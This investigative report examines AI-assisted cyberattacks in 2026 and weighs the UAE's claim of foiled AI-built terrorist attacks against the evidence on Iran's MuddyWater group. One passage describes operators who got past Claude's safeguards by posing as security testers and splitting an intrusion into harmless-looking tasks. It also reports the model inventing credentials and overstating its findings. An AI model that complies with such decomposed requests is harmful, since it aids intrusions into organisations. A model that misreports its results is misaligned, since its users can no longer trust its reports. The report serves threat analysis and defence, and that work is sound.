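An intruder who gets into a network usually arrives somewhere unimportant. They then have to work out what the network contains, collect passwords that give more access, and reach the servers that matter. This stage used to depend heavily on the intruder's experience.

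*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker, either a person or a small group, with low to medium skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which control traffic into an organisation's network, in over 55 countries. The attacker scanned the internet for exposed login pages and tried commonly reused passwords. After entering each firewall, the attacker took stored passwords and a map of the network behind it, then used AI-written scripts to sort this information for the next step.

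AI also helped plan the attacker's moves inside victims' networks. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, and in one case gave a service the complete layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach further systems. With this help, the attacker stole the full password databases of several organisations. But when a network differed from the plan, the attacker could not adapt, and usually gave up and tried another target. AWS did not name the Gulf among the regions where victims were concentrated, and nothing connects this attacker with the attacks that the UAE announced. AWS happened to publish its account on 20 February, according to Cybersecurity Dive, one day before the Council spoke of AI-built tools.

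The same attacker targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often do this before encrypting files, since a victim with intact backups can restore the files and refuse to pay. AWS did not report that the attacker then encrypted anything.

The companies have documented some use of AI in ransomware, though less than in phishing or coding. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, and a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

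More recently, criminals have often skipped the encryption and threatened to publish stolen data instead, and AI helps them by reading quickly. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for this kind of extortion. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a person into an account without a password, from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, criminals used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

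### From assistant to agent

The first well-documented attack using an AI agent was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, five months before the UAE's statement. Anthropic considered the group behind it Chinese and state-sponsored. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and "a handful of successful intrusions".

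The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave these to several copies of the model. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also decided whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

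That percentage measures Claude's share of the work, not its success. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. The US Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* notes that some researchers doubted whether the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported.

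In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had found criminals advertising tools that supposedly created autonomous agents, but had seen no evidence of anyone using such capabilities in real attacks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, because each company mainly sees misuse of its own models.

A few months later, Google's investigators examined a case in which an attacker who seemed to want money took over an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a set of instructions and had it plan, build and run a mass password theft in under six hours. The agents fixed their own errors as they went and collected thousands of credentials. Even so, Google wrote in September that it had not yet seen "fully autonomous pipelines" used against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*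 (2026).

That changed in the report of 16 November, in which Google's analysts described exploit_agent, a system they had found on an exposed server and that was connected to several AI models. It compared popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, with no person involved between those steps. Help Net Security adds that the configuration file contained comments in Russian and that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Somebody still had to build the system, pay for or steal access to the models, and decide what to do with the victims.

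Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* presents the exploit_agent attack as the first observed of its kind. Anthropic had already claimed a first in 2025, for an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Both claims can be right, because the 2025 operators approved each exploit before Claude used it and the owner of exploit_agent apparently did not.

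AI-agent attacks were no longer rare by then. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. Various attackers had used it since at least August against governments, banks, technology companies and others. ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once and can gain privileged access in under three hours, according to FBI statements quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) and Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). Google's analysts wrote that such programs "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch.

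An intrusion can be serious even when the AI has little autonomy. In several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's September report, a person directed every step. Even in the more automated operations, people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money. None of the report's cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so they may understate what attackers could do with better ones.

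### Cheaper attacks, weaker attackers or new methods?

People who call an attack "AI-enabled" may mean that AI makes known attacks cheaper, lets weaker attackers do more, or makes new attacks possible. The evidence for these three claims differed greatly in February 2026 and has since changed at different speeds.

There was already good evidence in February that AI reduces the work an attack takes. Google had seen government hackers use it to save time on research, messages and code, and had no reason to think that criminals would do otherwise. By September Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, was saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", as quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, readers now learn almost nothing about an attack from being told it was AI-assisted, and they would have learned only slightly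 more in February.

At the time, the FortiGate case was the best evidence of how AI helps weaker attackers. One person or a small group had produced as much software as AWS would normally expect from a well-resourced team. The operation reached many targets but failed against well-defended networks.

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one political campaign platform and built a search site that exposed supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic similarly found that the most dangerous users stood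 out for how they organised AI's work rather than for their technical skill.

The claim that AI enables new kinds of attack had little support in February. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not seen state hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Anthropic had called the 2025 espionage campaign "a fundamental shift", but it meant a shift in who did the work, since the operators relied mostly on standard, freely available tools. The claim is now partly true, because attackers have used AI to find previously unreported flaws, and to rebuild malware or attack patched flaws faster than most defenders can respond. Yet Anthropic wrote in September that none of the operations it described depended on an entirely novel technique.

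The Council's phrase "a qualitative shift in the methods employed by terrorist groups" could mean that such groups could now do what had previously taken a skilled team, which the FortiGate case made plausible. It could also mean that they had acquired new methods of attack, but the public evidence in February did not support that, and the Council provided no further evidence.

### Was it only poor security?

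Sceptics could argue that AI contributed little to most of the early cases. The FortiGate attacker got in through login pages that victims had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check, not through a flaw in the firewalls. Automated programs were guessing passwords on such pages long before language models existed. The attacker mostly failed where victims had installed their patches and closed unused connections, and AWS concluded that strong basic security remained the best defence. Sceptics could raise a similar objection to the 2025 espionage campaign, which used widely available tools and succeeded against only a few of about 30 targets.

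This reading was fair in February, and parts of it still hold. Google wrote in November that attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. The entry methods Anthropic listed for the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 are just as familiar.

But some later attackers used AI against the basic defences. A second check at login would have stopped the FortiGate attacker's password guessing, but the zero-day that Google reported in May could bypass such a check. That exploit may never have reached a victim, but the French-speaking hacktivist used Claude's help to exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, and created administrator accounts on at least four sites without a valid password. The sites' owners had no patch to install because nobody had reported the flaw.

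Speed causes a similar problem. The PaperCut campaign began within days, so an organisation that installs patches once a month would have been exposed for weeks. That schedule would have seemed reasonably careful a few years ago. According to IT-Administrator, zero-day exploits also rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. One unusual month is weak evidence, and defenders also use AI to find flaws, so attackers' use of AI may not be the main cause.

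The sceptics were largely right about how attackers got in before the UAE's announcement, but their argument applies less well now because good basic security has to work much faster.

### How investigators detect AI use

Investigators rarely see an attacker use a chatbot, so they usually rely on the AI company's logs, traces in the attacker's code, or files the attacker left exposed. Each of these can mislead them.

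AI companies' logs are the most detailed source. They contain the attacker's requests and the model's answers, and Anthropic used the pace and volume of requests to estimate how much of the 2025 campaign the AI had carried out. But a company can see only how its own models are used, and it may attribute requests to the wrong customer. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners. Other attackers combine many accounts behind one connection, which hides who made each request. A few avoid the companies altogether. According to DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*, one espionage group that attacked American hospitals escaped commercial providers' monitoring by installing an AI model directly on the computers it had hacked.

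Logs can also produce false alarms, because professional security testers ask many of the same questions as criminals. Criminals who pretend to be testers make intent harder to judge. Even when the intent is clear, the log may not show whether a script worked on the victim's network.

AI-written code has recognisable features. In the FortiGate attacker's programs, AWS found comments that only repeated function names, and more effort spent on formatting than on reliability. The cryptocurrency phishing kit contained chatty messages of the kind developers use to track what a program is doing, along with components from Lovable AI. The zero-day script in Google's May report had textbook formatting, long explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

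These traces suggest AI use, but some human programmers also write tidy, over-explained code. Analysts may miss the AI if an attacker deletes the comments. If the attacker copies a free program that someone else wrote with AI, analysts may wrongly conclude that the attacker used AI. Style also shows more about who wrote an exploit than about who found the flaw. In the May case, Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped with both, but the formatting is evidence only that AI helped write the exploit. The argument that AI helped find the flaw depends on the type of flaw.

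Exposed files can settle the question better than either, because they show how an operation worked from the inside. The FortiGate attacker left attack plans, stolen data and source code unencrypted on a public server, and exploit_agent came to light in a similar way. But such files come only from careless attackers, which may be one reason the early cases looked so clumsy. A plan on a server also doesn't prove that anyone carried it out, especially when an AI model wrote the plan and may have exaggerated its chances of success.

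Speed alone is poor evidence that attackers used AI, because ordinary scripts can also make hundreds of login attempts a minute. Fluent phishing messages are also poor evidence, because many criminals write well.

The Council has not said which kind of evidence it had. A national defence team would normally have the phishing messages, malware samples and records of traffic on its own networks, so traces in code are the most likely basis for the Council's claim. The Council credited unnamed international partners, so an AI company or a foreign government may also have shared information. Other analysts could examine code traces, as they did with malware found in the Gulf that showed signs of AI-written code.

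## What did independent investigators find in the Gulf in the same weeks?

On 20 February 2026, the day before the Council's statement, the security company Group-IB published a report on a hacking campaign in the Middle East and North Africa. Group-IB had first seen the attacks on 26 January and attributed them to MuddyWater, an Iranian group. The attackers sent phishing emails and used new malware, part of which showed signs of having been written by AI. In March, other investigators reported that the group had repeatedly targeted an energy and marine services company in the UAE.

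This is the best-documented campaign that overlaps with the Council's statement in time and place, but no source identifies its attacks as the ones the Council stopped.

Group-IB called the campaign Operation Olalampo, which is also the name of a Telegram account the attackers used. MuddyWater has been active since at least 2017. MITRE ATT&CK's *MuddyWater*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, describes it as an espionage group within Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security and names the UAE and Saudi Arabia among its targets in the Middle East.

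### How the attacks worked

Most of the attacks began with an email that had a Word or Excel file attached. The file contained a macro, a small program stored inside a document, which could not run until the reader allowed it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that many of MuddyWater's documents looked blurred when opened, with a message that gave an older version of Office as the reason. When the reader clicked "Enable Content", the macro removed the blur to show a normal-looking document while it unpacked and started the malware.

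Group-IB identified four pieces of malware. One of them, GhostFetch, was a downloader, a program that fetches other programs. It first checked for signs that it was running on an analyst's test machine, such as very little memory or a mouse that never moved, and shut down if it found any. Otherwise it fetched GhostBackDoor, which let the intruders run commands and copy files remotely. A second downloader, HTTP_VIP, installed AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-support program. The attackers had programmed HTTP_VIP to avoid one health-care company's network, which turned out to be a trap that defenders had set for hackers.

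The fourth program, CHAR, received commands through a Telegram bot, an automated account on the messaging app. An intruder sent the bot a command, CHAR ran it on the victim's computer, and the result came back as a message. On the victim's network, this looked like ordinary encrypted Telegram traffic. But the method also exposed the attackers, because Group-IB identified the bot from a sample of CHAR and studied the bot's message history.

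The history covers 6 to 12 October 2025 and 28 January to 1 February 2026. In October the operators looked up a network's administrators and tried to upload a file. Group-IB knew the filename from earlier MuddyWater attacks, where the file had held passwords stolen from web browsers. In January the operators mostly checked which user account they had access to. Group-IB thinks some of the January commands were tests on the attackers' own computers.

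Group-IB reported that, besides using email, MuddyWater tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in servers connected to the internet. Group-IB did not list the victims of those attempts.

### Four attempts on one company

Unit 42 described four waves of attack on one energy and marine services company over six months. The attackers wrote each lure for a different reader.

| Date | Lure | Intended reader |
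|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2025 | Progress report using the vocabulary of subsea pipelines | Project engineers |
| 30 January 2026 | Spreadsheet of payments and cash flow, in UAE dirhams | Finance and supply-chain staff |
| 30 January 2026 | Air Arabia booking for a flight from Abu Dhabi to Thiruvananthapuram, in southern India | A person associated with the company |
| 11 February 2026 | Spreadsheet titled as a consumption report | Not stated |

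The most revealing of these is the airline booking, which gave a passenger's name and a corporate fare for a flight on 17 December 2025, more than six weeks before the attackers sent it. Unit 42 concluded that they had probably taken the details from emails or itineraries stolen earlier. If so, someone connected with the company had lost data before the January attacks began. Sending the booking as a Word file instead of the usual PDF was a little clumsy.

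The company was most likely in the UAE, but Unit 42 no longer says so. Unit 42 originally placed it there and called it a long-term partner of Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. It later changed "UAE" to "Middle East" in its descriptions of the company and removed the passage about Aramco. The update notes, dated 23 and 27 March, list only extra resources and "clarifying copyedits". Unit 42 may have wanted to make the victim harder to identify, or it may have become less sure. The UAE location is now an inference from the dirhams and the flight from Abu Dhabi, which remain in the revised text.

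Group-IB did not name a country either. It described lures that imitated "an energy and marine services company in the Middle East", and thought the attackers were targeting the company or its contractors. The two investigations overlap, because both found the same Telegram bot and control servers, the computers attackers use to direct their malware. Unit 42 calls MuddyWater "Boggy Serpens" and CHAR "LampoRAT".

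Neither investigator reported whether any of the four waves got the attackers into the company's network. The Telegram history contains one possible clue. On the evening of 30 January, the day of the second and third waves, someone used the bot to check a computer's network settings, look for the server that manages user accounts and list the files on the desktop, all in under two minutes. The computer may have belonged to an employee who had opened the spreadsheet, but it could also have been a researcher's. After Unit 42 deliberately infected a test machine with other malware, it watched MuddyWater's operators run almost the same checks there.

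### How strong is the evidence of AI?

The main evidence is a few emojis that Group-IB found in four of CHAR's status messages. Programmers often make software print these short messages so that they can see what it is doing. Emojis also appear in the Telegram history, where a tick marks a successful download and a cross marks a failed one.

Malware authors usually prefer plain text, which displays properly on any system and gives analysts less to recognise, but chatbots often add emojis when someone asks for a Telegram bot or a tool that runs in a text window. Group-IB concluded that an AI model had probably written parts of the code and that the attackers forgot to clean up the messages. Unit 42 called the emojis "a strong indication" of AI use.

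That may be slightly too confident, since stylistic traces like these can also come from human programmers or copied code. The two companies' agreement adds little evidence, because they examined the same program and noticed the same feature. MuddyWater's record is a better reason to believe them. The Hacker News pointed out that the finding fits Google's earlier report that the group was experimenting with AI to develop malware. The emojis and this history make AI assistance likely, though not certain.

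Group-IB also found a decoy website on one of the control servers and thought it "highly likely" that AI had generated it. The single-page site advertised a digital marketing business, but its buttons only scrolled the page and its social media icons led nowhere. Such a page could make a server look harmless to someone checking its address, but it has little use as an offensive tool, and a website template could produce much the same result.

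Even if the investigators are right on both points, AI had a limited role in the campaign. The emojis are in the part of CHAR that handles commands, and CHAR could do little more than run commands and move between folders. Group-IB reported no signs of AI in GhostBackDoor, the most elaborate of the four programs. The likely AI-written code was therefore in one of the simpler tools, whereas the Council said attackers used AI to develop "sophisticated" ones.

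People also carried out the intrusions themselves. The Telegram history shows operators mistyping commands, getting error messages and trying again. The attack was at most AI-assisted, and neither investigation found evidence of an AI agent choosing targets or moving through a network.

The ticks and crosses already appear in the messages from 6 October 2025, so MuddyWater had probably used AI to write this code at least four and a half months before the Council announced "a qualitative shift". The Council may have discovered the change late or had different attackers in mind.

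### Why investigators blame MuddyWater

Group-IB attributed the campaign to MuddyWater with "high confidence", mainly because of what the attackers had reused. One control server displayed the same web page as a server from MuddyWater attacks in October 2025. The macros hid and unpacked the malware in the same way as the group's earlier ones, and ran the same pointless calculation to outlast automatic security checks. On another server, Group-IB found tools that it knew from previous MuddyWater operations.

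CHAR also contained the user name "Jacob", as did BlackBeard, an older backdoor that analysts attribute to MuddyWater. A finished program may keep the name of the folder and user account in which it was built. An outsider could copy a published technique fairly easily but would be less likely to reproduce the user name.

One clue to the operator's language is a typing error in a list of commands that Group-IB recovered. The commands had been entered while setting up a control server, and one was a meaningless string of four letters in Arabic script. On a Persian keyboard, the keys for those letters spell a common command when the keyboard is set to English, so the operator had apparently forgotten to switch languages. On an Arabic keyboard, two of the four letters would have been different, which makes an Arabic-speaking operator less likely.

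A keyboard setting does not identify a government, and a careful hacker could plant such a mistake to mislead investigators. A single line in a long, dull list would be an odd place for it, however. Unit 42 noticed that an operator had contacted its test machine at 17:00 Tehran time, near the end of the Iranian working day, but people in neighbouring countries are also at work then.

The larger weakness is that most of these links are to earlier attacks, which other analysts had attributed to MuddyWater. If those analysts were wrong, Group-IB repeated their error. Hacking groups also share tools, and Unit 42 found signs that MuddyWater had cooperated with another Iranian group in early 2025, so the exact team is harder to establish than the country. Still, with so many separate similarities, the attribution to MuddyWater is well supported, and much better supported than anything the Council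 published about its own attackers.

### Does the campaign match the Council's statement?

*UAE Foils Organised Terror-Linked Cyber Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026), from News On AIR, part of India's public broadcaster, carries the Council's text. That text can be compared point by point with Operation Olalampo.

| The Council's statement | Operation Olalampo | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic phishing | Emails with infected Office files, written for particular readers | Yes |
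| Attempts to infiltrate networks | Backdoors, and attempts to exploit flaws in servers | Yes |
| AI used to develop tools | Probable AI-written code in one backdoor | Yes, in a modest sense |
| Vital sectors | An energy and marine company, probably in the UAE | Yes |
| Announced on 21 February, with no dates for the attacks | First seen on 26 January, with control servers active until 15 February | Possible |
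| Ransomware | None reported | No |
| Aim of disrupting services | Mainly espionage | No |
| "Terrorist groups" | A group tied to a state intelligence ministry | No |

The matches are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Many attacks involve phishing and intrusion, and energy companies are common targets. AI-built tools were more distinctive in February, but other attackers had them too. The last known control server became inactive six days before the statement, which is consistent with the Council's account, but the Council gave no dates, so many other dates would have fit as well.

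The mismatches are more informative, although each has a possible explanation. MuddyWater has used ransomware as a disguise before. According to Unit 42, it posed as a ransomware gang called DarkBit when it attacked the Technion, an Israeli technical university, in February 2023. The Council could have found ransomware that neither company saw, or it could have assumed that ransomware would follow. Access gained for spying can later be used for sabotage, so an official who found Iranian hackers inside an energy company during a regional crisis might well have feared disruption. But Unit 42 concluded that the group's focus was still espionage, and nothing in this campaign's lures and tools suggests otherwise.

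The word "terrorist" is harder to explain, because the Council had previously described MuddyWater's work as espionage. In October 2025 it sent defenders an advisory called *MuddyWater's New Malware Toolkit Driving International Espionage* (UAE Cyber Security Council, 2025). On 8 December it named the group to them again, warning of phishing emails that impersonated government bodies and invited people to seminars (UAE Cyber Security Council, 2025). In February the Council may have chosen harsher and vaguer words for a public audience, or it may have been talking about someone else.

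The Council knew about Operation Olalampo by 26 February, when the Abu Dhabi financial centre ADGM (2026) described the campaign in its weekly security bulletin and listed the Council as the source. The entry summarises Group-IB's findings, including the possible use of AI, but does not mention the attacks the Council had announced five days earlier.

ADGM rated the campaign's severity as medium and the overall threat that week as "guarded", the second-lowest of its five levels. Those ratings would be surprising for an attempt to destabilise the country, but ADGM was judging the danger to financial firms and may not have known what the Council knew.

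Group-IB published its report one day before the Council's statement and did not mention the Council. The timing is not enough to show whether the report prompted the statement. The Council follows such research closely, and both of its 2025 advisories on MuddyWater relay the work of outside researchers, so officials might have read the report and decided to announce their own success against the same attackers. But they might equally have been preparing the statement for days without knowing that the report was coming.

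### Other campaigns of January and February 2026

Several other operations resemble part of the Council's description, but none that investigators have made public fits it better overall.

The campaign with the most similar use of AI took place in Iraq. *Dust Specter APT Targets Government Officials in Iraq* (Singh, 2026) described attacks that the security company Zscaler observed in January. The hackers impersonated Iraq's foreign ministry and hid malware on a genuine Iraqi government website. Their code contained emojis and a placeholder number that often appears in AI-generated programs, so the evidence of AI is a little broader than for CHAR. Zscaler suspected an Iranian group, with medium to high confidence. But the targets were Iraqi officials, and Singh reported no victims in the UAE.

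Another Iranian group, Nimbus Manticore, sent fake job offers to people in the aviation and software industries in February. Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) names targets in Saudi Arabia and Australia for this wave and says the group has long focused on Israel and the UAE. The researchers found signs of AI in this group's malware too, including overly cautious error handling and wordy function names, but reported them only in tools used after the war began on 28 February. That was too late for them to be part of the attacks the Council had announced.

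MuddyWater was running more than one operation. A later ADGM bulletin describes separate intrusions in early February, in which the group used two other malware families and targeted a financial institution among other organisations. ADGM gave these intrusions a high rating, above Olalampo's, but did not give the victims' locations. SecuriTricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) reports that researchers who examined servers the group had left exposed also found the UAE among its targets, along with Israel, Jordan, Egypt, Portugal and the United States. That summary gives no dates for the attacks.

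The criminal cases match the Council's statement in different ways. The attacker who used AI to break into FortiGate firewalls until 18 February may have been preparing for ransomware, which would match the ransomware part of the statement better than Olalampo does. ADGM rated the FortiGate campaign high in its bulletin of 26 February. But the attacker seemed to want money and is not known to have attacked anyone in the UAE. The Nova gang's claim in January that it had attacked Dubai Air Wing involves both ransomware and an Emirati victim, but there is no sign of AI or a political aim in its announcement.

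MuddyWater's long interest in the UAE also makes the overlap with Olalampo less remarkable. Dream Group, a cybersecurity company, traced phishing that MuddyWater carried out against the UAE and several other countries between February and October 2025. If the Council had made its announcement in almost any month of that period, investigators could probably have found a MuddyWater campaign under way at the same time.

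The Council did not say whether it had seen one campaign or several, so it may also have been describing several operations. Olalampo could then explain the phishing and the AI-built tools, while the ransomware came from a criminal gang or an unpublished attack. This would resolve the most obvious mismatch, but the "terrorist" aim that the Council attributed to the attacks as a whole might then apply to only some of them.

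## Who was behind the attacks, and why were they called terrorist?

On 21 February the Council blamed the attacks on unnamed "terrorist groups". Three days earlier, Al Kuwaiti had classed the 21 hacking groups the Council was tracking as state-sponsored (15 of them), criminal or hacktivist, with no terrorist category. Either the attackers were not among those 21 groups, or the Council had started calling some of them terrorist.

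Hackers linked to Iran are the most likely attackers, though the evidence is circumstantial. Al Kuwaiti has openly blamed them for later attacks. The word "terrorist" is little help in identifying the attackers, because Al Kuwaiti uses it loosely and Emirati law defines it very broadly.

### Al Kuwaiti's three kinds of threat

Al Kuwaiti divides threats into cybercrime, cyberterrorism and cyberwarfare. He listed the three in a 2025 interview with The National and explained them more fully in November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Over 40 cyber groups tried to attack UAE infrastructure amid regional crisis* (2026). In his account, cybercrime includes fraud, blackmail, impersonation and defamation. Cyberterrorism is the use of digital platforms to spread extremist ideas, undermine the country's leaders and threaten social cohesion. He warned that it could produce lone attackers or sleeper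 cells. Cyberwarfare covers operations that states may support, including campaigns to influence public opinion.

On a podcast in the spring, he gave an example of cyberterrorism, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Iran Deploys ChatGPT in Growing Cyber Offensive Against UAE, Says Official*. He said extremists had built a replica of the Kaaba, the shrine in Mecca, on the gaming platform Roblox and simulated its destruction by Western forces, and that they were encouraging children to carry out "lone wolf" attacks.

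The attacks announced in February don't fit this definition, because intrusions, ransomware and phishing don't spread an ideology. Al Kuwaiti's classification would put a ransomware gang's attacks under cybercrime and a state-backed attack on a power company under cyberwarfare.

But he doesn't always keep the three apart. At a conference in September, he said attacks on energy, water and health care combined all three, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE smart homes, IoT devices, cars targeted amid attack surge* (2026). He also said attackers had used household devices and car cameras in their campaigns "to send a message of terror". In this looser sense, an attack is terrorist if it is meant to frighten people, whoever carries it out. The Council probably meant something similar in February, when it wrote of attacks "of a terrorist nature" that aimed to destabilise the country.

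### What counts as terrorism under UAE law

Under the UAE's main counter-terrorism statute, *Federal Law No. (7) of 2014 Combating Terrorism Crimes* (2014), a crime under any other law becomes a terrorist crime if someone commits it for a "terrorist purpose". The offender must intend a "terrorist consequence" or know that the act may cause one. These consequences include frightening people, seriously damaging property, breaching public security and "any act taken against the State". The statute does not define cyberterrorism.

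For hackers, the underlying crime would usually be one defined in the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes*. Anyone who deliberately damages or disrupts the systems of a government body or critical facility faces prison and a fine of 500,000 to 3 million dirhams (about $136,000 to $817,000). The law also makes it a crime to design or possess a program in order to commit a cybercrime, so it would cover AI-built tools that nobody had used yet.

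Another article of the cybercrime law is closer to Al Kuwaiti's idea of cyberterrorism. It punishes people who run websites to promote, finance or recruit for terrorist groups. Lawmakers amended it in 2024, according to HAS Law Firm.

Read literally, the 2014 definitions would cover almost any attacker the Council could have had in mind. Hackers who try to shut down a water company clearly intend serious damage. A ransomware gang may want only money, but it knows that locking a hospital's computers could endanger patients, and under the law that knowledge is enough. Attackers who failed would also be covered, because planning or seeking to commit a terrorist crime carries the same penalty as committing it.

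The law does not settle whether a state body can be a terrorist organisation. It defines a terrorist organisation as any group of two or more people that commits or plans a terrorist crime, whatever the group's status or location. A team of hackers in a foreign intelligence service would seem to fit, and so would a proxy, an outside group that acts for a government. But a separate article on conspiracy lists foreign countries alongside terrorist organisations, which suggests that the drafters saw them as different.

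This uncertainty makes little difference in hacking cases. Under the cybercrime law, damaging government or critical systems is a crime against state security, whoever does it. Acting for a foreign country or a terrorist group aggravates the offence, so prosecutors don't need to call a government's hackers terrorists to seek a heavy sentence.

### What the label achieves

In court, a terrorist purpose would still raise the penalties. It can double the maximum prison term for lesser offences, and it replaces life imprisonment with the death penalty. Prosecutors also have no time limit for bringing a case. The 2014 law has a separate offence of threatening the country's stability, punishable by death or life imprisonment, and the Council's phrase "an attempt to destabilise the nation" comes close to describing it.

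But the Council is not a court or a prosecutor, and its use of the word in a press statement does not trigger any of these consequences. The Cabinet issues the official list of terrorist organisations, and the Council did not say the attackers were on it or mention any arrests or charges. Both laws apply to crimes committed against the UAE from abroad, but the penalties have little effect on hackers in a country that will not extradite them.

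The political effect was probably more important, because the word "terrorist" allowed the Council to condemn the attacks strongly without accusing a government. This was useful in February, when Iran and the United States were still negotiating and openly accusing Iran could have drawn the UAE into the dispute. But the Council had also described cyberattacks as terrorist in 2024, so the word may simply be its usual term for serious ones.

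The breadth of the legal definition has also drawn criticism from Human Rights Watch (2014), which warned that the law opened the way to terrorism prosecutions of people who peacefully oppose the government. One article punishes anyone who publicly declares hostility to the state or a lack of loyalty to its leaders. If "terrorist" can cover a dissident, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service, readers can learn very little from the word about who attacked the UAE.

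### What it takes to blame someone

Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, usually involves several steps. Investigators can often use malware and server addresses to connect an attack with earlier ones by the same group. To connect the group with a government, they need other evidence, such as the operators' language and working hours, their choice of targets, or secret intelligence. Showing that the government ordered a particular attack is harder still, especially if a proxy carried it out. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private group's attack only if it instructed, directed or controlled the group.

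Careful investigators therefore explain which of these steps they have completed, how confident they are and why. Group-IB did most of this when it attributed Operation Olalampo to MuddyWater. The Council did none of it in February, although a government can name a suspect and state its confidence without releasing its evidence.

AI may make attacks harder to attribute. Recorded Future warns in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (July 2026) that AI can remove many of the habits analysts use to recognise a group. Code written by a model may no longer reflect its operators' style, language or holidays.

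In November, Al Kuwaiti similarly said that AI agents had made attacks difficult to trace, particularly those by states or large organisations, according to The National's *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict* (2026). Yet a day later, Ali reported him as saying that specialists had traced the attacks and identified who was behind them. Both statements could be true if the attacks were hard to trace but the specialists succeeded. He did not explain how they had done it.

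The MuddyWater case suggests that attackers who use AI still leave investigators plenty of evidence. AI probably wrote part of the group's malware, but Group-IB could identify the group from what it had reused.

### The possible attackers

Iranian state hackers have long targeted the UAE. Greig mentioned two cases when reporting the Council's statement. In 2025, researchers linked malware aimed at Emirati aviation, satellite communications and transport to hackers who may belong to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had previously reported that suspected Iranian hackers were targeting the UAE's aerospace, aviation and defence industries. MuddyWater's campaign also fits the timing of the attacks and probably involved AI-written code.

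The main objection is that MuddyWater seemed to be spying, while the Council described ransomware and an attempt to disrupt services. But other Iranian hackers carry out sabotage. CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the IRGC, attacked a water utility in Ireland and left people without water for two days, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Iranian Hackers Used ChatGPT to Plan ICS Attacks*. The attackers needed little skill, because many organisations connect industrial equipment to the internet and keep the default password.

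The phrase "terrorist groups" would fit proxies and hacktivists better than a government agency. Al Kuwaiti had also said on 18 February that regional tensions were mobilising hacktivists. Some of these groups may be fronts for a state. Ababil of Minab, for example, presents itself as a hacktivist group, but Recorded Future thinks it is probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry. During the war, the group claimed responsibility for disruptive attacks on the Los Angeles Metro and a Saudi-based maintenance company.

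However, ordinary hacktivists mostly deface websites or flood them with traffic, and the Council mentioned neither. They also seek publicity, although a failed attack would give them little to boast about.

Ransomware gangs are the obvious suspects for the ransomware. They usually want money rather than political upheaval, so the Council may have misread or exaggerated their motive. But a gang may also be working with a state. In 2024 the FBI and the US Defense Department said that hackers tied to Iran's government had worked with ransomware gangs on attacks in several countries, including the UAE, as Greig noted.

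Such cooperation can benefit both sides. Hackers who have broken into a network for a government can pass their access to a ransomware gang, which gains a victim without breaking in itself. The hackers may take a share of the ransom, and their government may benefit from disruption it can plausibly deny causing. Analysts who examine only the ransomware would see a criminal tool and could miss signs in the break-in that point to a state-sponsored group.

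A state could therefore be behind an attack even if the attackers demand a ransom. But state hackers may also use ransomware to earn extra money privately, so their involvement does not prove that the government ordered it.

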